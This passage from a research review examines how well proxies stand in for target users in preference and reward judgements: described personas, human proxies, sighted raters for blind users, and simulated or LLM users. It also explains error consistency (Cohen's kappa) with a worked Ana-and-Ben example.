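Described users are often the only practical option. To get judgements from the real users, Ma and colleagues would have had to contact 2,830 people, each of whom supplied one question to the benchmark. WildChat identifies its users only by scrambled internet addresses, which several people may share, so Zhang and colleagues had no direct way to reach them. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) notes that researchers cannot reach the original writers in older collections of personal writing, and that judgements by others may therefore not be a completely reliable measure of personalisation.

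Privacy is a reason to leave users unidentified, but Zhang and colleagues' annotators read real people's conversations, which can contain sensitive information even without a name. Invented personas protect privacy better because they need not contain anyone's data, but then there is no real person whose judgements the raters can predict.

Described users also allow controlled comparisons that would be hard to run with real ones. Li and colleagues gave nine agents the same 74 tasks and changed only who was asking. On average, the agents met 69% of requirements with the original instructions and 44% when personas made the requests. Real users would have brought different tasks as well as different ways of asking, which would have made the two harder to separate. Because the researchers knew each persona's full goal, they could also tell whether the persona had omitted a requirement or the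 agent had mishandled it.

The method works well for questions that the description can settle. If a user has asked for a vegetarian recipe and the answer contains bacon, a stranger can mark it as a failure. *Less Is Personal* (2026) separates such questions from broader ones. Three annotators read a user's history and judged whether each output was faithful to the task, whether it matched the user's style, and which output they preferred overall. They could check style against the history, but they had less basis for judging which output the user would prefer, because the user might want to write differently from before.

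### Asking the users as well

A stronger test would have real users judge the same answers as the raters who worked from their descriptions. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, but *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) comes close. Participants talked to an AI system and rated how similar its style was to their own. For 96 of the 314 conversations, three outsiders then rated the similarity as if they were the user. However, the outsiders worked from the conversation rather than a description of the user, and similarity of style is only one part of what makes a reply good.

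The returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* and the annotators in the study by He and colleagues also gave first-party labels, but neither study had human proxies judge on their behalf.

Researchers could add a check on a small group of users they can contact. Each user would label the answers and then correct their profile, and new raters would judge the answers again using the corrected version. If accuracy rose, the original profile was partly at fault. In the orchard example, a full correction would let a careful rater match Ana on all 50 clips instead of 38. If accuracy stayed low, either the raters had misapplied the profile or Ana's judgements depended on something she had failed to put into words.

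## Whether proxies find the same cases hard

Suppose Ana labels 100 clips on two occasions and changes her answer on 20 of them. Ben tries to predict her labels and also gets 20 wrong, but these may not be the same 20 clips. The developers can use Ben's hesitation to decide which clips to save for Ana's return only if the clips he finds hard tend to be the ones where she changed her answer.

### Error consistency

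Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of shared difficulty, which they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa for whether two raters are right or wrong on each item, regardless of which labels they give. If the raters have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on this share of items:

expected = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

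Comparing this with the observed share gives

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Kappa is positive if the raters tend to fail on the same items and negative if they tend to fail on different ones. If each rater fails on 20 items, kappa is 1 when all 20 coincide and −0.25 when none do.

Suppose Ana repeats herself on 80 of 100 clips and Ben predicts 70 correctly, so *p*₁ is 0.8 and *p*₂ is 0.7. The share expected by chance is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. If the observed share is 0.74, kappa is 0.12 / 0.38, or about 0.32. Ana and Ben both fail on 12 clips, twice as many as expected by chance. If Ben hesitated on exactly the 30 clips he got wrong, setting them aside would remove 12 of Ana's 20 difficult clips, compared with about six if 30 clips were chosen at random.

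*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a paper on vision models, gives an equivalent formula that also works for a panel:

κ = 2*C* / (1 − expected)

Here *C* is the covariance between one rater's results (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and the share of the panel that got each item right. It is positive if the rater tends to do better on items that more of the panel got right. Developers with several proxies could use it to check whether Ana wavers on the clips that most proxies get wrong.

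Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) describe the limits of this measure in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. When two raters are equally accurate, a kappa of 0.3 is what would result if one copied the other's result on 30% of items and was independent on the rest. But kappa can't be high if the raters' accuracies are far apart. With accuracies of 80% and 70%, one rater must be right and the other wrong on at least ten clips in 100, so kappa cannot exceed 0.74. If one rater never fails, kappa is 0 whatever the other does. Kappa estimates are also noisy. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. With 50 clips, the interval around the kappa of 0.32 above would run from about 0.03 to 0.6.

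People tend to find the same cases hard when a task has an objective answer. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people who had identified objects in altered pictures, such as silhouettes, after seeing each one for a fifth of a second. The participants made errors on the same pictures much more often than chance would predict. Image-recognition networks shared errors with one another even more consistently, but on two of the three kinds of altered picture, they shared errors with people only about as often as chance would predict. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a later set of such comparisons and found that the gap between people and networks held up, although many reported differences between networks could be noise. This is encouraging for human proxies, but the pictures had objectively correct answers, unlike the question of what Ana considers respectful.

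### What counts as an error for Ana

Ben is wrong when his label differs from Ana's, but Ana can't be wrong in that sense because her label is the standard. The nearest equivalent is a reversal, where she gives a different answer when asked again. Developers could also record when she takes a long time to answer or says she is unsure.

Ana's inconsistency can inflate error consistency (kappa), because the same change of answer can count against both her and Ben. Suppose she gives her usual answer 90% of the time on every clip, and Ben always predicts her usual answer. The developers ask her twice and score Ben against her first set of labels. She reverses herself on 18% of clips, and they mark Ben wrong on 10%. Kappa comes out at about 0.59, although Ben never misjudged her usual view and no clip was harder than any other. Whenever Ana departs from her usual answer in the first session only,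 the developers record a reversal for her and an error for him. Scoring Ben against a third set of her labels would remove the problem and bring kappa to 0.

Some overlap could remain even if Ben found none of the clips hard. If Ana has no view on certain clips and answers at random, he will disagree with her on about half of them, however confident he is. It would be better to have Ben label the clips twice as well and compare his reversals with hers. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for reward judgements, so the evidence on whether proxies share a target user's difficulties is indirect.

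### Where the difficulty comes from

A clip can be hard because the options are nearly tied. If a self-driving car will kill two pedestrians whichever way it goes, Ana and Ben may both hesitate. In the retest described earlier, participants repeated slight preferences less often than strong ones, as expected if near ties are hard. But whether two options are tied depends on the person's standards, so Ben will share Ana's near ties only if he gives similar weight to the same features. The self-driving car dilemma is a tie for someone who only counts deaths, but may be easy for someone who also considers which pedestrians were obeying the law.

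Other difficulties come from Ana herself. She may not have decided what she means by respect, may have a feeling she can't explain, or may change her standards partway through. Ben can't experience her indecision, though he may be undecided about different clips. But if he has to predict her labels from her reasons, he will probably do badly on clips similar to those she couldn't give a reason for.

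Ben also has difficulties that Ana does not. Perhaps Ana, but not Ben, saw a neighbour invite the agent into an orchard before the clip began. He may also project his own opinions onto her, as relatives sometimes do when predicting a patient's wishes. Neither problem will necessarily make him hesitate. The emotions that every group of outsiders missed in social media posts were probably obvious to the people who wrote the posts.

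If both people label each clip twice, the pattern of their answers gives a clue to the source of the difficulty.

| Ana | Ben | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changes her answer | Changes his answer | The options are nearly tied for both |
| Changes her answer | Repeats himself | Ana's view is unsettled |
| Repeats herself | Changes his answer | Ben knows he lacks information, or is guessing |
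| Repeats herself | Repeats the wrong answer | Ben is missing context without realising it, or projecting |

Two labels per person are weak evidence about any single clip, because a rater who chose by coin toss would give the same label twice half the time. How often raters repeat their labels is more informative across a group of similar clips.

The people who read reward from others' faces struggled with mostly the same participants as the model did, but those participants presumably knew their own feelings, so difficulty shared by a proxy and a model may not extend to the target users.

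### Preferences that change during the task

The best evidence about what target users find difficult comes from interviews by Blair and colleagues. After labelling 50 clips or dilemmas, each participant spent about ten minutes discussing how they had decided, what they had found difficult and whether their labelling had changed.

In the study of respect, several people started with simple ideas, such as staying within a boundary. Seven broadened their definitions when they saw clips that challenged their first view. Five of the seven also reconsidered after the system suggested features they had not mentioned. At least one participant kept their original view despite the suggestions.

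Participants in the driving study gave similarly mixed accounts. One realised they needed new factors when the original ones were equal, so a near tie can lead someone to change their standards. Another said their "rules remained consistent". A third could explain many decisions but relied on "first instinct" or "vibes" for several of the harder dilemmas.

If Ana's standards change, Ben may mislabel clips that she no longer finds hard. Suppose she begins by judging only whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then sees a clip that persuades her that throwing rubbish over the boundary is disrespectful too. If the developers show Ben only her early labels, he will learn the old rule and mislabel later clips in which the agent throws rubbish, even though Ana now finds them easy. The developers could prevent this by asking her to review her early labels before they show them to him.

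If some clips make many people reconsider, Ben might waver on the same ones as Ana. His second thoughts would then help the developers choose which clips to discuss with her. Ben and Ana could still reach different conclusions. The participants in the respect study saw the same 50 clips and ended up with different standards.

Instinct is harder to assess. A judgement Ana can't explain may still be stable, because she might have the same gut reaction to a clip every time. Ben could match it if he shared her instincts, but her explanations would give him little help. Blair and colleagues did not ask participants to label the same clips again, so their study can't show whether people were less consistent when they relied on instinct.

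The interviews also depend on memory, and people may have changed their standards without noticing or mentioning it. On the other hand, the conversation with the system was meant to make participants reflect, so they probably changed their minds more than they would in ordinary labelling. The interviews show that these difficulties exist, but the study included no proxies, so it can't show whether proxies share them.

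### Sighted people in place of blind users

Studies of technology for disabled people offer a different kind of evidence, because researchers sometimes replace the intended users with people who are easier to recruit. Sears and Hanson (2011), in *Representing users in accessibility research*, note that researchers who study how people use computers widely accept the need for representative users, but that accessibility studies have not always used them. *What Do We Mean by "Accessibility Research"?* covers 477 papers with user studies, of which 38 used proxies, and 32 of these also included disabled participants. Proxies were most common in autism research, where seven of 31 papers used them. Most papers that used proxies gave no reason, but some cited sparing participants effort or getting around communication difficulties, among other reasons.

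When researchers have collected judgements from both proxies and target users, each group has noticed problems the other missed. In *Accessible Visualization via Natural Language Descriptions* (2021), 30 blind and 90 sighted readers ranked four descriptions of a chart by usefulness. The first covered how the chart was built, including its axes and colours. The second gave statistics, such as the highest value, and the third described overall trends. The fourth added context or an explanation, such as a financial crisis causing share prices to fall.

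Blind and sighted readers both found descriptions of trends useful, but sighted readers ranked context among the most useful content and blind readers ranked it among the least. Nineteen of the 30 blind readers said firmly that a description should leave out the writer's interpretations, and one wanted time to interpret the numbers before reading anyone's analysis. Only four of the 90 sighted readers wanted such content excluded, while 37 said that the most useful descriptions told a story or offered a deeper insight. Sighted readers also agreed with one another more than blind readers did, so a panel of sighted raters would have looked reliable while missing a problem that most of the blind readers raised.

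These sighted readers gave their own opinions. They might have done better if the researchers had asked them to judge for someone who couldn't see the chart. The researchers also recruited the two groups differently, finding sighted readers through a paid survey site and blind readers through friends and Twitter, and the blind readers had more formal education on average.

Agreement was closer in a study where sighted people knew that the purpose was accessibility. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) had 16 blind or low-vision people and 59 sighted people rate descriptions of images in Wikipedia articles. For the 68 descriptions that both groups rated, the groups' average ratings correlated on every question, whether or not the sighted raters had seen the image. But blind and low-vision raters tended to prefer longer descriptions,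 and sighted raters did not, so sighted raters would probably be less likely to penalise a system whose descriptions were too short. The correlations may also overstate how well the groups agreed, because the descriptions ranged from very poor to very good, and people can agree about the extremes but disagree about the descriptions in between.

Sighted raters can catch some errors that blind users cannot. Kreiss and colleagues used them to help check whether image descriptions were true, which someone who can't see the image can't do. In *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), eight sighted people rated walking directions from 1 to 7 for correctness and for usefulness to a blind or low-vision person. Directions from a fixed template averaged 3.9 for correctness but 2.0 for usefulness. The researchers asked sighted people to rate usefulness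 because blind participants were hard to recruit, and warned that these ratings probably differed from blind participants' preferences.

Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, divided the work between target users and proxies. To build a model that predicts how highly people would rate AI descriptions of street scenes, they first asked six blind or low-vision people to judge some examples. The participants found the descriptions reassuring and practical but disliked how the information was presented. They wanted a short overview followed by details, with directions, and distances in metres or steps. They had little use for general warnings to watch out for cars.

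The researchers then hired 25 sighted people to rate descriptions on a larger scale. They decided sighted people could not judge how frightening a description would be for a blind user, or whether the user could act on it, so they replaced these questions with ones a sighted person could answer from the picture, such as whether the directions and distances were right, whether the description covered hazards, and whether it included anything that wasn't there.

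This is a sensible use of proxies, but it changes what the ratings measure. A description could pass every visual check and still frighten a blind pedestrian, and a model that scored well against these ratings might not detect the problem. Kim and colleagues argue that the pilot had already shown that the descriptions were reassuring, but six people are too few to establish this for blind users in general. The sighted raters also judged overall quality and whether a description was concise or had enough detail. Blind participants had disagreed about the right amount of detail, so a sighted rater could agree with only some of them.

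Developers can see how much the choice of raters matters by reporting a separate score for each group. *Updating CLIP to Prefer Descriptions Over Captions* (2024) did this for an automatic measure of image descriptions, comparing it with ratings from blind and low-vision people, sighted people who could not see the image, and sighted people who could. Extra training brought the measure closer to human ratings overall but did not significantly change its agreement with them about irrelevant details.

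All these studies compare average ratings or rankings. They show which problems each group noticed, but not which items individual raters found hard to judge.

### Simulated users

A proxy can also have no human difficulties at all, the opposite extreme from Ben. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward functions for simulated robots. In each of five rounds, a judge picks the best and worst of six videos of the resulting behaviour, and the language model uses these choices to improve its next attempt. In the first set of experiments, the judge was a program that chose by the task's built-in score.

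Yu and colleagues call these choices "proxy human preferences" and acknowledge that they are probably easier to learn from than real ones. A program's choices may not reflect people's biases or their inability to rank some videos, and they are never intransitive, as when someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Because the program never reverses itself, its error consistency with Ana's reversals would always be 0. An experiment with such a judge can't show how well a method works on the cases that people find hard. The researchers therefore ran further trials with people, whose choices were much noisier, and report that the method still worked.

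Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) compared simulated users with real ones in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, to learn which explanations of an AI's decisions help people with tasks such as predicting its next decision. The simulated users were small decision trees that learned each task from ten examples. Real participants saw ten examples and then answered 30 test questions. The researchers analysed answers from the 156 participants who passed comprehension checks.

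The simulations predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven of these appeared among all participants, and 13 among the better-scoring half in each condition. Real users' scores varied more than simulated ones. On one task they clustered near 30 out of 30 and near 15, the score expected from guessing, apparently because some people worked out how to use the explanations and others did not. The simulated users were therefore better stand-ins for people who had understood the task. But selecting the top half after seeing the scores also removes much of the variation, which makes differences easier to detect even if the simulated users are no more like these people than like the rest.

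On another task, people did better than the simulated users on some questions. The task was to decide from an explanation whether the AI had used a forbidden feature, and the answer depended on whether the feature's weight was zero. People tended to use zero as the cut-off. The decision tree learned a larger cut-off that fitted the ten examples equally well, then failed on test questions where the weight was small but not zero. Nofshin and colleagues could have corrected this with different examples, but only after discovering the problem by testing real people.

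Language models seem a more promising substitute because they can read the same material as a person. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used them to repeat an earlier study of how readily people rely on AI. In that study, 50 participants saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to use the full answer or look the question up. The questions covered five subjects, and the answers began with strong, moderate or weak certainty, making 15 combinations. Depending on the subject, people relied on 83–90% of the most confident answers and 6–15% of the least confident.

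The best simulated user missed the human reliance rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It missed the differences between subjects by 8.3 points, compared with an expected error of about 3.5 for a second sample of people and 4.6 for assuming that the subject made no difference. One small model always looked the answer up, so it could not reproduce the variation. Giving the models varied personalities did not solve the problem. For one of them, it reduced the error in reliance rates from 37.8 points to 20.0 but raised the error in differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2.

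The best simulated user put the 15 combinations in roughly the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the certainty of the wording had such a large effect that ordering them by certainty alone would have given a correlation of 0.94. The simulated user captured this obvious pattern but missed the subtler one, and human proxies could easily do the same.

Wang and Hu tested open models with up to 72 billion parameters but none of the leading commercial ones, which may do better. In the human results, only eight of the 30 differences between pairs of subjects were clearly distinguishable from chance. The original study did not release individual participants' choices, so we can't tell from its data whether the simulated users were unsure about the same questions as people.
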